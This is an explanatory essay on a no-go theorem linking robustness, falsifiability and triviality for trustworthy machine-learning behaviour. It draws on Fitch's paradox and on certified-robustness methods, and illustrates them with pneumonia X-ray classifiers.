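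Factivity also fails if the "similar" states are all in the future, because a model that will be accurate after a year of use may not be accurate now. Counting the present state as one of the similar states fixes this.

### Robustness

Hornischer compares a model that an attacker can fool to a Gettier case. Suppose a network correctly classifies a stop sign, but a small sticker on the sign would make it return "speed limit" instead. The correct answer corresponds to the true belief in a Gettier case, and the long training that produced it corresponds to the justification. He thinks the answer still isn't trustworthy because it lacks robustness.

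The comparison supports Robustness where the correct answer stays the same, as it does when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. It gives much less support where the correct answer changes too. The perfect model in the earlier blood-test example violates the principle.

A defender of Robustness can point out that the theorem doesn't specify what "relevantly similar" means. The term could cover only inputs that call for the same answer, as it does in some of Hornischer's examples. Two prompts to a language model might be similar if they are synonymous, and two applicants assessed by a loan model might be similar if they differ only in gender or disability status. A perfect model would satisfy Robustness under any such definition.

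This reply works, but it also makes the theorem's conclusion harmless. Triviality would then mean that the lender's model makes the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in gender, which is what a fair lender wants. The theorem is troubling only if similarity can hold between cases that call for different answers, as it can when similarity means closeness in pixels. A hospital can't easily redefine similarity this way for X-rays, because knowing which X-rays call for the same answer requires the diagnoses it bought the model to provide.

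### Countermodels

Hornischer presents Countermodels as a minimal requirement that a behaviour be falsifiable. His example is a model that reads handwritten digits. For the label "7" to be informative, there should be some image on which the model clearly withholds it, such as a neat 2 or an all-black square. For the pneumonia model, an X-ray of perfectly clear lungs would be such an image. The digit model may also withhold "7" from a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, but this is not a clear case, because a slightly longer stroke would change the result.

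The principle is less attractive for behaviours we want the model to show everywhere. Suppose a model is at least 90% accurate at every hospital but one, and that hospital is similar to several where the model succeeds. The model never robustly fails, so Countermodels is false of "at least 90% accurate". Yet this model has a better record than one that fails at a whole group of similar hospitals and satisfies the principle.

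One way to defend Countermodels is to enlarge the set of states, for example by making each state a pair of a model and an input. Countermodels then requires only that some model robustly withholds the label on some input. The model that always answers "healthy" does this for "pneumonia", since it never returns that label. But Robustness also has to hold in every state, so it now applies to every model in the set.

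### Moore-closure

A Moore sentence, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, has the form "p, but I don't know that p". It can be true, but the speaker can't know that it is. The counterpart for a model is a behaviour that is present but not robust, φ ∧ ¬□φ. Moore-closure uses a related formula:

ψ = φ ∨ □¬φ

This holds when the model either shows φ already or robustly doesn't show it. It fails only when the model doesn't show φ in its current state but does in some similar state. An attacker could exploit this by changing the input slightly, so ψ amounts to "nobody can easily trick the model into φ". Hornischer argues that if we have good reason to trust φ, we must have some reason to think such tricks don't work, and this reason makes ψ trustworthy too.

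Five X-rays in a row can illustrate the formula. Each is similar to itself and its immediate neighbours, and the model labels only the first two "pneumonia".

| X-ray | φ: the label is "pneumonia" | □φ | ◇φ | ψ: no easy trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes |

X-ray 4 shows why someone might find Moore-closure excessive. The model robustly withholds the label there, so no small change can trick it. But a small change can trick it at X-ray 3, which is similar to X-ray 4, so ψ holds at X-ray 4 without holding robustly. If trustworthy behaviour must be robust, then Moore-closure requires that small changes also fail to trick the model at every similar X-ray. That seems to be more than anyone had in mind when they trusted the label.

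Hornischer can reply that the row isn't a counterexample, because Moore-closure concerns only trustworthy behaviours and the label wasn't trustworthy, since it isn't robust at X-ray 2. He also proves that ψ is globally robust whenever φ is, on two natural definitions of robustness, one with a fixed margin at every input and one that lets the margin shrink.

### Fitch's paradox of knowability

The proof of Theorem 2 adapts an argument that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent it to him in 1945, and scholars identified the referee as the logician Alonzo Church only in 2005. Fitch apparently saw nothing paradoxical in it. Philosophers rediscovered the argument in the 1970s and used it against the view that every truth is knowable.

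Suppose a piece of Roman pottery is buried in a field, and nobody ever finds out. Then it is true that there is pottery in the field and nobody ever knows it. If every truth is knowable, someone could know this one. That person would have to know both that there is pottery in the field and that nobody ever knows it. But people can know only what is true, so nobody would know about the pottery, which contradicts the assumption that this person does. This truth is therefore unknowable. Anyone who holds that every truth is knowable must deny that there are any unknown truths, which is absurd.

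The argument uses two facts about knowledge: that it implies truth, and that knowing "p and q" means knowing p and knowing q. Hornischer's □ obeys the same two rules, so we can replace "known" with "robust" and "can be known" with "is robust in some state".

| Fitch's argument | Hornischer's version |
|---|---|
| p is true | The model doesn't show φ |
| Someone knows p | The model robustly doesn't show φ |
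| Every truth can be known | Every absence of a trustworthy behaviour is robust in some state (Countermodels) |
| "p, and nobody knows p" is one of the truths | ψ is one of the trustworthy behaviours (Moore-closure) |
| So every truth is known | So every absence of a trustworthy behaviour is robust |

Many philosophers try to block Fitch's paradox at the premise in the fourth row. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, traces the paradox to the tacit assumption that if p and q are among the propositions under discussion, so is "p and q". Fan drops this assumption and constructs a case with three states in which every truth under discussion is knowable but one is unknown. Moore-closure is the same kind of assumption, but Hornischer states it explicitly.

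Rejecting Moore-closure for models, however, requires a different reason from Fan's. Fan argues that nobody can coherently regard "p, and nobody knows p" as something they might come to know, but engineers can understand "nobody can easily trick the model into φ" and to some extent test it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other proposals, and three of them suggest ways to limit Countermodels:

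- Neil Tennant would apply the principle that truths are knowable only where knowing the truth wouldn't involve a contradiction. Similarly, Countermodels could apply only to behaviours whose absence can be robust without contradiction. This exempts ψ, as the proof below will show. Critics call Tennant's restriction ad hoc, but it seems reasonable for models, since it only excuses us from finding an example of something impossible.
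- Michael Dummett would apply the principle only to basic statements. The counterpart would require countermodels for single labels but not for combinations. This excludes too much, because a combination such as "pneumonia or tuberculosis" has obvious countermodels.
- Dorothy Edgington would allow people in one situation to know what is true in another. For models, this would make Countermodels empty. "The model doesn't label X-ray 3 'pneumonia'" is true whichever X-ray we look at next, so it is robust everywhere without anyone having found a clear case.

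### The proof

Let φ be any trustworthy behaviour. The aim is to show that ◇φ and □φ hold in exactly the same states.

1. Factivity gives □φ → φ. Applied to ¬φ, it gives □¬φ → ¬φ, which is equivalent to φ → ◇φ. Together these give □φ → ◇φ, which is half of the result.
2. For the other half, Robustness already gives φ → □φ. So it is enough to prove ◇φ → φ.
3. Suppose this is false. Then there is a state s where ◇φ holds but φ doesn't. In the row above, X-ray 3 is such a state.
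4. At s, φ is false. So is □¬φ, because ◇φ is its negation. Therefore ψ, which is φ ∨ □¬φ, is false at s.
5. By Moore-closure, ψ is trustworthy.
6. By Countermodels, since ψ fails at s, there is some state t where □¬ψ holds.
7. ¬ψ is equivalent to ¬φ ∧ ◇φ. So □(¬φ ∧ ◇φ) holds at t, and by the rule for "and", □¬φ and □◇φ both hold at t.
8. By Factivity, □◇φ implies ◇φ, so ◇φ holds at t. But ◇φ is the negation of □¬φ, which also holds at t. This is a contradiction.
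9. So there is no such state s, and ◇φ → φ holds everywhere. With Robustness, this gives ◇φ → □φ.

(If only Weak-factivity is available, its first part replaces step 1 and its second part is enough for step 8.)

A state is borderline if the model doesn't show φ there but does show it in a similar state. The state t would have to be borderline, and so would every state similar to it. But a borderline state always has a similar state in which the model shows φ, and that state isn't borderline. So t can't exist for any model.

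So unless ψ never fails, applying Countermodels to ψ requires an example of something impossible. In effect, this rules out borderline states. Countermodels is plausible for a label, where a clear X-ray of healthy lungs is an easy example, but Moore-closure extends it to a behaviour for which no example could exist. The two principles are therefore much stronger together than either looks alone.

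### What triviality means

On the row of five X-rays, the label "pneumonia" isn't trivial, because ◇φ holds at X-rays 2 and 3 but □φ doesn't. The theorem therefore implies that the row violates at least one principle. The table shows that Robustness fails, because X-ray 2 has the label but a neighbouring X-ray doesn't. Factivity holds, and Countermodels holds for the label because the model robustly withholds it at X-rays 4 and 5.

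Now take four X-rays in two pairs. One pair shows the same severe pneumonia at two exposures, and the other shows the same healthy lungs at two exposures. The X-rays in each pair are similar to each other but not to those in the other pair, and the model labels only the first pair "pneumonia". Count every globally robust behaviour as trustworthy. All four principles then hold:

- Each X-ray is similar to itself, so Factivity holds.
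- Both X-rays of the ill patient get the label, so the label is robust.
- Both X-rays of the healthy patient lack it, so its absence is robust too, as Countermodels requires.
- No small change can trick the model on any of the four X-rays. So ψ holds on all of them and is therefore robust, as Moore-closure requires.

The label is trivial here because ◇φ and □φ both hold on the first pair and neither holds on the second, but the model still distinguishes the ill patient from the healthy one. Triviality in this theorem means only that similar cases never differ in whether the model shows the behaviour. Triviality is harmless where the classes are well separated, as with the separate clusters under Theorem 1.

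### When Robustness does all the work

Theorem 2 has more premises than it needs when similarity is symmetric, meaning that if s′ is similar to s, then s is similar to s′. Similarity defined by a fixed distance has this property. When similarity is symmetric, Countermodels and Moore-closure follow from Robustness by a short argument in Hornischer's appendix.

Suppose φ is globally robust and the model doesn't show φ at s. If it showed φ at some similar state s′, then by Robustness it would show φ at everything similar to s′, including s. It doesn't show φ at s, so it doesn't show φ at any state similar to s. The state s is therefore its own countermodel, so Countermodels holds. In every state, then, the model either shows φ or robustly doesn't, so ψ holds everywhere. A behaviour that holds everywhere is robust, so Moore-closure holds too, provided every globally robust behaviour counts as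 trustworthy.

Hornischer supports the four principles by pointing out that they are all true when robustness means a fixed margin. This support is weak, because under that definition a robust behaviour has no borderline states, so Countermodels and Moore-closure are true only because nothing could violate them.

The other three principles also imply Robustness if similarity is symmetric. Steps 3 to 8 of the proof don't use Robustness, so those three principles are enough to prove ◇φ → φ. If the model shows φ at s, then by symmetry every state similar to s has a similar state that shows φ, namely s. By ◇φ → φ, each of those states shows φ too, which is what Robustness requires. Someone who accepts symmetry but rejects Robustness because of the blood-test example must therefore reject at least one of the other three principles as well.

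Countermodels and Moore-closure make separate contributions to the argument only where similarity isn't symmetric. One such case is performative shift, in which using the model changes the patients or data it receives. Hornischer suggests treating one state as similar to another if the model's use leads from the second to the first. This relation has a direction because use runs forward in time.

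Suppose staff at Hospital B learn from the model's mistakes how to take clearer X-rays, and the model's accuracy there rises from 88% to 92% within a year and stays there. At Hospital C, its accuracy stays at 60%. Let φ be "the model is at least 90% accurate", and count each state as similar to itself.

| State | Similar states | φ | □φ | ◇φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B, first month | Itself and Hospital B a year later | No | No | Yes | No |
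| Hospital B, a year later | Itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital C | Itself | No | No | No | Yes |

Here φ is globally robust, because once the model reaches 90% accuracy, further use doesn't bring it back below 90%. A hospital would want this guarantee. The property φ isn't trivial, since ◇φ holds in Hospital B's first month but □φ doesn't. Factivity holds, and Hospital C is the countermodel for φ.

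The theorem still applies, so either Moore-closure or Countermodels must fail. If ψ isn't trustworthy, Moore-closure fails. If ψ is trustworthy, Countermodels fails for ψ, because ψ is false only in Hospital B's first month, and even then it is about to become true.

Giving up Moore-closure does little harm in this example. The case for the principle depended on φ being something an attacker wants to induce, like a false label. When φ is high accuracy, being easily "tricked" into φ only means that the model is about to improve, so we don't need a guarantee against it.

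### What the theorem does not imply

Theorem 2 concerns whether four principles are consistent with useful behaviour. It doesn't predict that a model's accuracy will fall at Hospital B, and it applies equally to a model that never leaves Hospital A. Unlike the argument from two versions of Hospital B, it doesn't depend on a lack of evidence. Someone who knew every patient's diagnosis would still face the conflict between the four principles.

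The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect model. Suppose only the first two patients in the row of five have pneumonia, so all five of the model's labels are correct. "Classifies as pneumonia" isn't robust, because it stops after X-ray 2. "Classifies correctly" is a different behaviour, and it is robust because the model shows it on all five X-rays. Although this behaviour is trivial, it is the one a patient would want.

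If the model mislabelled X-ray 3, "classifies correctly" would fail there and would no longer be robust at X-rays 2 and 4. But a hospital doesn't need every label to be correct, and it can still require at least 90% accuracy across its patients as a whole.

Because the rules for □ are so weak, the theorem also applies to properties other than robustness. Hornischer gives the example of explainability, where □φ means that we can explain why the model shows φ. Factivity then requires only that explanations be correct. He finds most of the other assumptions plausible too and concludes that Countermodels must be the one that fails. If so, there is some explainable behaviour that the model sometimes fails to show, and nobody can explain its absence on any input.

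### Other impossibility results about trust

Several other results share the theorem's vocabulary, and some share its ancestry in twentieth-century logic, but they prove different things.

According to the University of Cambridge, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen showed in 2022 that for some problems, a stable and accurate neural network exists, but no algorithm can produce it, however much data the algorithm receives. Hornischer's theorem, by contrast, shows that if the four principles hold, a trustworthy behaviour with a decision boundary doesn't exist at all.

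Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve.

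One of their proofs concerns a system that checks whether computer programs always finish running. They write a program, G, that takes another program and a record of the system's work on it. If the record shows that the system approved the program, G runs it and returns a different output. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If the system is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs the system has correctly approved. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore prove that G always finishes. But the system can't approve G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that approval, and G would have to return an output different from its own. So people who trust the system can solve a problem the system can't.

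This argument does not depend on similarity between inputs, and it poses no problem for Hospital B. A pneumonia classifier can be accurate and trusted in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, because nobody expects it to solve every problem a human can.

A more closely related result is the "consistent reasoning paradox" in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024), which concerns different descriptions of the same problem. In one example, a patient receives two chemotherapy treatments at different dose rates, and the task is to reach a total dose in the shortest time. The same rate can be written in many ways, such as 1 or 0.999…, or described by a computer program that calculates it.

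Bastounis and colleagues prove that if each problem in a collection comes with only one description, some AI answers them all correctly. But any AI that accepts every description and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. They call an AI trustworthy if it never answers incorrectly. An AI that accepts every description can therefore be trustworthy only if it sometimes says "I don't know". They prove that there is such an AI that, given enough time, solves every problem in the collection that has a single correct answer.

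Letting a model answer "I don't know" doesn't resolve the conflict in Theorem 2. Suppose the pneumonia model declines to answer on X-ray 3. X-ray 2 is still the last one it labels "pneumonia", so that label still isn't robust there. Declining may well prevent a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't remove the label's decision boundary.

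## Weaker definitions of robustness and what each gives up

A fixed margin of robustness satisfies all four principles of Theorem 2, so it makes every trustworthy behaviour trivial. Anyone who wants a trustworthy label with a decision boundary needs a weaker definition, under which at least one principle fails. Hornischer examines one definition that lets the margin vary from input to input and another that replaces the margin with a probability. Another approach, developed by computer scientists, lets a classifier decline to answer near the boundary.

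### A margin that can shrink

Non-uniform robustness requires some margin at every input where the model shows the behaviour, but the margin can be arbitrarily small. Formally, □φ holds at s if, for some ε > 0, the model shows φ on every input within ε of s. Theorem 1 instead assumed the same ε for every input.

Suppose a model measures lung density on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports pneumonia if the density is above 0.5. The margin is 0.2 at a density of 0.7 and 0.001 at a density of 0.501. Every density above 0.5 has some margin, so "pneumonia" is globally robust even though the model does not report it for half the scale. The chain argument behind Theorem 1 fails here because each step must be shorter than the current margin, so no number of steps leads from 0.7 to 0.5.

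A set is open if, for every point in it, all sufficiently close points are also in it. A behaviour is non-uniformly robust exactly when the inputs that produce it form an open set. □φ picks out the interior of the set of inputs where φ holds (the points whose sufficiently close neighbours are all in the set), and ◇φ picks out its closure (the set plus every point it comes arbitrarily close to).

One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require choosing a measure of distance. Suppose someone changes each of the 50,176 pixels in an image by 0.02. The largest change to any pixel is 0.02, but the ordinary geometric distance between the two images is 4.48. With a fixed margin of 0.1, the images count as similar by the first measure but not by the second, and Hornischer notes that nobody has settled which measure is right. The usual measures all give the same open sets, so the choice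 doesn't affect non-uniform robustness.

Factivity, Robustness and Moore-closure all hold under this definition, so Countermodels has to fail. It fails for ψ, the claim that nobody can easily trick the model into outputting "pneumonia". ψ is false only at a density of exactly 0.5, where the model does not output the label but would after any increase, however small. Countermodels requires an input where ψ is false with some margin, which would take a whole interval of densities. Countermodels does hold for "pneumonia" itself, because the model clearly does not output that label at a density of 0.2.

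The same argument works for real images. ψ fails exactly on the boundary of φ, which consists of the images that don't show φ but have images arbitrarily close by that do. Any ball around a boundary image contains an image that shows φ and so isn't on the boundary. The boundary therefore has no interior, which means ψ never fails with a margin.

Giving up Countermodels costs little in this case, because the principle demanded an example of something that can't exist.

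### Why almost every neural network qualifies

The definition's main weakness is that it excludes almost nothing. Hornischer imagines a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a stop sign, and a classifier that outputs "yes" when the estimate is above 0.9. Ordinary networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change to the image changes the estimate by as little as one likes. If the estimate for some image is 0.93, it changes by less than 0.03 for all images within some distance of that one, and the classifier outputs "yes" for all of them. The label "yes" therefore meets the definition of global robustness, even if the network is badly trained.

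The result also depends on whether the classifier says "yes" at exactly 0.9. If it did, rather than only above 0.9, some images with an estimate of exactly 0.9 would have neighbours with estimates just below 0.9, and "yes" would no longer be robust. No test could detect this difference, because the two classifiers behave identically on practically every image.

For digital images the definition is weaker still. Two different images with 256 shades per pixel are at least 0.004 apart, so the only image within 0.003 of a given image is that image itself. Every behaviour is then robust on every image. (The triviality of Theorem 2 also returns, but harmlessly, because φ, □φ and ◇φ now all mean the same thing.)

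The protection a shrinking margin offers depends on how steep the network is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that standard feed-forward networks without attention layers have a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is L and a score clears its threshold by g, the label can't change within a distance of g/L. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) calculated upper limits on this constant for two networks that classify small photographs. The limit was on the order of ten million for a network with standard training and about 16 for one trained to keep it low. For a raw score that clears its threshold by 1, these limits guarantee margins of about one ten-millionth and 0.06. The actual margins may be larger because the limits are cautious, but a guarantee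 of one ten-millionth is worthless when the smallest possible change to an image is 0.004. Non-uniform robustness does not distinguish between the two networks.

Setting a minimum margin is an obvious repair that brings back uniform robustness. Hornischer also considers replacing pixel-based distance with a notion of similarity closer to human perception. Fewer sets would then count as open, so fewer classifiers would automatically be robust. Nobody has supplied such a notion, and a hospital would need one that reflects how similar two X-rays look to a radiologist.

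Another option is to report how large a behaviour's margin is instead of whether the behaviour is robust. Hornischer mentions a measure from Ruan and colleagues that takes the largest margin for each input and averages these across inputs. This would distinguish the steep network from the shallow one. But it could hide a problem, since the average margin could be 0.1 when half the X-rays have a margin of 0.2 and the other half have almost none.

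### Ruling out hairline gaps

Hornischer notes in passing that a slightly stricter definition changes which principle fails. It requires trustworthy behaviours to be regular open sets, meaning that each equals the interior of its closure. This rules out open sets with gaps of zero width. If the lung model output "pneumonia" at every density above 0.5 except exactly 0.7, the set of densities with that label would be open but not regular open, because taking the closure adds 0.7 and taking the interior keeps it.

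Countermodels now holds for every trustworthy behaviour. Suppose φ is regular open and the model fails to show it on some input, but never with a margin. Then every input has φ-inputs arbitrarily close by, so the closure of φ is the whole space. Since a regular open set equals the interior of its closure, φ is also the whole space, which contradicts the assumed failure.

Moore-closure fails instead. In the lung example, ψ holds at every density except 0.5. Because of this single missing point, ψ isn't regular open and doesn't count as trustworthy, even though "pneumonia" does.

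This result doesn't help with the stop sign, because the "yes" region of a continuous network is also regular open, unless the network's estimate equals 0.9 at some point without dropping below it nearby. The drawback of non-uniform robustness therefore doesn't come from losing a particular principle.

### Robustness as a high probability

Probabilistic robustness depends on how often similar cases show the behaviour. For each state s, we choose a probability distribution over states that gives more weight to those similar to s, such as the images produced by adding random noise to an X-ray. Then □φ holds at s if a state drawn from this distribution shows φ with probability above a threshold τ, so ◇φ holds if that probability is at least 1 − τ.

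Machine-learning researchers use a closely related concept, the probability that predictions stay correct under random changes. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing training methods, distinguishes this from adversarial robustness, which depends on whether any harmful change exists. Hornischer's definition differs from both in requiring only that the behaviour stay the same, whether or not it is correct. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) shows that developers can sometimes calculate such a probability instead of estimating it by sampling. Under stated assumptions about the noise, a large enough margin guarantees that a noisy example gets the correct label with at least a chosen probability.

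Hornischer gives a small example to show that this definition can be nontrivial. It uses two X-rays, a and b, with τ = 2/3. The model labels X-ray a "pneumonia" but not b, and this label, p, is the only trustworthy behaviour. A case drawn from around a is a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. A case drawn from around b is equally likely to be a or b.

| X-ray | p | Probability of p nearby | □p (above 2/3) | ◇p (at least 1/3) | □¬p |
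|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 75% | Yes | Yes | No |
| b | No | 50% | No | Yes | No |

The label isn't trivial, because ◇p holds at b and □p doesn't. Robustness holds because the label is robust at a, the only X-ray that has it. Weak-factivity holds because τ is at least 1/2 and each X-ray gives itself a probability of at least 1/3. Moore-closure holds because ¬p is robust nowhere, so "p or robustly not p" is true exactly when p is. The Countermodels condition fails because b lacks the label but neither X-ray lacks it robustly.

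The label "pneumonia" lacks a clear counterexample here only because the example is so small. It would be a serious drawback if a useful label could never have one. If we add an X-ray c of perfectly healthy lungs, whose similar cases are all copies of itself, then c robustly lacks the label, so Countermodels holds for "pneumonia". We can also count ψ as trustworthy. It is true at a and c, false at b, and robust wherever it is true. Countermodels then fails only for ψ, as it did with shrinking margins.

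Corollary 3 applies the no-go theorem to this definition. For any threshold τ from 1/2 to 1 and finitely many states, Weak-factivity, Robustness, Countermodels and Moore-closure together still imply triviality. With τ = 2/3, triviality means that the probability of finding a given trustworthy behaviour nearby is never between 1/3 and 2/3.

This is much milder than triviality with a fixed margin. In the row of five X-rays, the model labels only the first two "pneumonia". If the probabilities used for each X-ray are 1/2 for itself and 1/4 for each neighbour, or 3/4 for itself and 1/4 for its only neighbour at either end, then the probability of "pneumonia" nearby is 100%, 75%, 25%, 0% and 0% along the row. None of these lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the label is trivial and all the principles can hold, even though the label changes between the second and third X-rays. With a fixed margin, the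 label would have to stay the same along the whole row.

But the result depends on the noise. If the noise at each X-ray assigns a probability of 1/3 to that X-ray and to each neighbour, the probability at X-ray 2 falls to exactly 2/3. That isn't above the threshold, so robustness fails even though the model and the X-rays haven't changed.

Hornischer also applies the definition to language models, which can give different outputs to the same prompt. A state is then a prompt together with one output, and the similar states are the other outputs the model might have produced. In this setting, Robustness alone forces triviality. In one of his examples, the prompt asks for an interesting fact about Paris and the behaviour is mentioning Paris. With τ = 0.7, mentioning Paris is globally robust only if each prompt produces it either more than 70% of the time or never. A request to name any European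 capital would break this rule if Paris came up in 40% of the answers, which hardly seems like a defect.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold has to be at least 1/2, because otherwise a label and its absence could both be robust on the same X-ray. The definition doesn't otherwise specify a value. A threshold close to 1 allows only very rare exceptions, but a threshold of exactly 1 would rule out every behaviour, since no probability is above 1.

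*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for requiring robustness to most changes rather than to the worst possible one. Training against the worst change tends to lower accuracy, and the paper reports that the weaker requirement reduces this drop and takes considerably less computation. The weaker requirement suits a hospital concerned about variation from breathing and scanner noise.

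This definition suits a hospital with a motivated attacker much less well. Suppose the toy model described earlier, which reports pneumonia when its total is above zero, computes a total of 0.5 for some X-ray. Random changes of 0.02 per pixel would practically never reverse the label, so the model would count as robust on that X-ray even at a threshold of 99.9999%. But an attacker could easily reverse the label with changes of the same size. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because the attacker isn't choosing changes at random.

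Any threshold below 1 also leads to the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If 95% is enough to accept a statement, we should accept that each ticket will lose, even though one must win. Similarly, suppose a model checks each scan for 100 diseases, and each finding stays the same on 99% of noisy copies. Every finding is robust at a threshold of 95%, but the full list stays the same on only about 37% of copies if the changes occur independently, and on none if each copy changes exactly one finding. A doctor who relies on the whole report therefore can't assume it is robust just because each finding is.

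Simple inferences can fail too. Hornischer constructs a case in which p is robust and "if p, then q" is robust, but q isn't. Suppose there are three X-rays, a, b and c, and the distribution around each one assigns it a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. The model labels a and b as abnormal, but only a as pneumonia. Around a, "abnormal" has a probability of 3/4, and so does "if abnormal, then pneumonia", which fails only on b. "Pneumonia" has a probability of 1/2. With τ = 2/3, both premises are robust at a, but the conclusion isn't.

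Hornischer suggests borrowing from Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, which requires, roughly, that a statement's probability stay high when relevant information comes in. The lottery statements fail this test. If we learn that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has won, the probability that ticket 1 has lost drops from 99% to 50%. A robust label would have to stay probable given further facts about the noisy copies, such as that the patient had breathed out. Hornischer presents this as an idea worth working out, so it is too early to say which classifiers would pass.

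### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Leino and colleagues keep different labels apart by adding an extra output, ⊥, which means the model declines to answer. They call a model globally robust if, whenever two inputs are within ε of each other, either they get the same label or at least one of them gets ⊥. The inputs that get ⊥ therefore form a band between the labels. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, contrasts this band with an infinitely thin decision boundary, which is all that non-uniform robustness requires.

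To build such a model, Leino and colleagues start with an ordinary network that gives each label a score, and calculate an upper limit on how fast each score can change as the input changes. Suppose an X-ray scores 3.0 for "pneumonia" and 1.0 for "healthy", and neither score can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.2, each score can change by at most 0.8, so the gap of 2.0 can shrink by at most 1.6. "Pneumonia" stays ahead, and the model gives that answer. Within a distance of 0.3, the gap could shrink by 2.4, so a model that has to guarantee this larger distance declines to answer.

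This gives global robustness. The model answers only when it can guarantee that the underlying network gives the same label to every image within ε/2. Suppose two X-rays at most ε apart got the answers "pneumonia" and "healthy". The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the underlying network would have to label it both "pneumonia" and "healthy", which is impossible.

The network described earlier, with a limit of about 16, is one of theirs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it classified 77.0% correctly, compared with 85.7% for a network with standard training. For 58.4% of the photographs, its label was both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under changes of up to 0.14 in geometric distance. It classified another 18.6% correctly without that guarantee, and would decline to label them if the guarantee were required.

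Randomised smoothing is another way to build such classifiers, based on probability. It adds noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. It reached 64.2% on the same test, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. Checking all the photographs also took over ten hours instead of under half a second. Smoothed classifiers may give no answer when they can't certify the leading label with enough confidence. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving these cases out of the results would overstate the guarantee.

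Later work has made the guarantees more dependable. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier that the proof-checking tool Dafny has verified as correct. The certifier needs only the network's scores for an image, not the image itself, because the limits on how fast the scores change apply to every input.

Declining to answer doesn't make the remaining answers robust in Hornischer's sense. Suppose the underlying model labels the first two X-rays in the row of five "pneumonia" and the rest "healthy", and the new model answers only if the underlying model gives all similar X-rays the same label.

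| X-ray | Underlying label | Answer with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| 2 | Pneumonia | Declines |
| 3 | Healthy | Declines |
| 4 | Healthy | Healthy |
| 5 | Healthy | Healthy |

The model answers "pneumonia" on X-ray 1 but declines to answer on X-ray 2, so Robustness fails for that answer. A weaker principle requires only that if the model answers "pneumonia" on an X-ray, the underlying label is "pneumonia" on every similar X-ray. Williamson's margin-for-error principle has the same form. Under the weaker principle, the model may decline to answer on the next X-ray even though the label is still "pneumonia", just as the woman may still feel cold but no longer know it.

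Dropping Robustness isn't enough to escape the theorem, because the other three principles imply Robustness when similarity is symmetric. The table shows where another principle fails. At X-ray 2, a small change can produce the answer "pneumonia", so ψ is false there. But ψ is true at X-ray 1, so it is never robustly false around X-ray 2 or anywhere else in the row. Moore-closure therefore fails if ψ isn't trustworthy, and Countermodels fails if it is. This seems harmless, because the underlying label of X-ray 2 is "pneumonia". Abstention prevents small changes from turning "pneumonia" into "healthy", which is the error that matters to a patient.

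The main drawback is that the model leaves some cases unanswered. A model that always declines is globally robust by this definition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, so a claim of robustness means little without the share of cases the model answers. They would like the model to decline only on unrealistic images. That is impossible for a disease that develops gradually, because any chain of small steps from an ill patient's X-ray to a healthy one has to pass through images on which the model declines. An attacker could also deny a patient a diagnosis by altering her X-ray so that the model declines. Even when the model answers, Brau and colleagues point out that if it is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it will give the same wrong answer for nearby inputs.

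### Solutions borrowed from Fitch's paradox

Since the no-go theorem reuses Fitch's proof, Hornischer suggests trying philosophers' solutions to the paradox on models. One solution, from Dorothy Edgington, restricts the knowability principle to actual truths, but it would make Countermodels empty if applied directly to models. Williamson has criticised her proposal, and others have defended versions of it, including Julian Schlöder, whose version uses possible "courses of inquiry".

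A more useful translation might borrow from Schlöder and require that testing could establish that the model does not show a behaviour on a given X-ray. Engineers could meet it even for ψ, by testing a borderline X-ray and its neighbours. But □ would then stand for evidence about the model instead of robustness, so this translation would replace the principle rather than repair it.

Kvanvig, in *Restriction Strategies for Knowability*, calls the common theme of responses to the paradox a non-starter. He is arguing against antirealists, who hold that truth depends on what people can know and need the knowability principle to express that view. A hospital has no comparable commitment to Countermodels, so it can restrict that principle without giving up anything it believes.

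Other solutions change the logic. Heinrich Wansing proposes a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. This could block the proof of Theorem 2 at the point where it derives a contradiction about some state t. But the result seems unacceptable for a classifier, because t would be an input on which the model both can and can't be tricked, and no such input exists.

Changing the assumptions about knowledge looks no more promising. Robert Nozick denied that someone who knows "p and q" must also know p, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson has found versions of the paradox that don't need this principle. It also reports that related paradoxes arise for rational belief, which can be false. Corollary 3 is similar, since probabilistic robustness doesn't guarantee that the model shows the behaviour in the present state.

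### The definitions compared

| Definition | What it requires | What fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform robustness | The same margin at every input | None of the four principles | No trustworthy label can change along a chain of similar cases |
| Non-uniform robustness | Some margin at every input | Countermodels | Almost every neural network qualifies |
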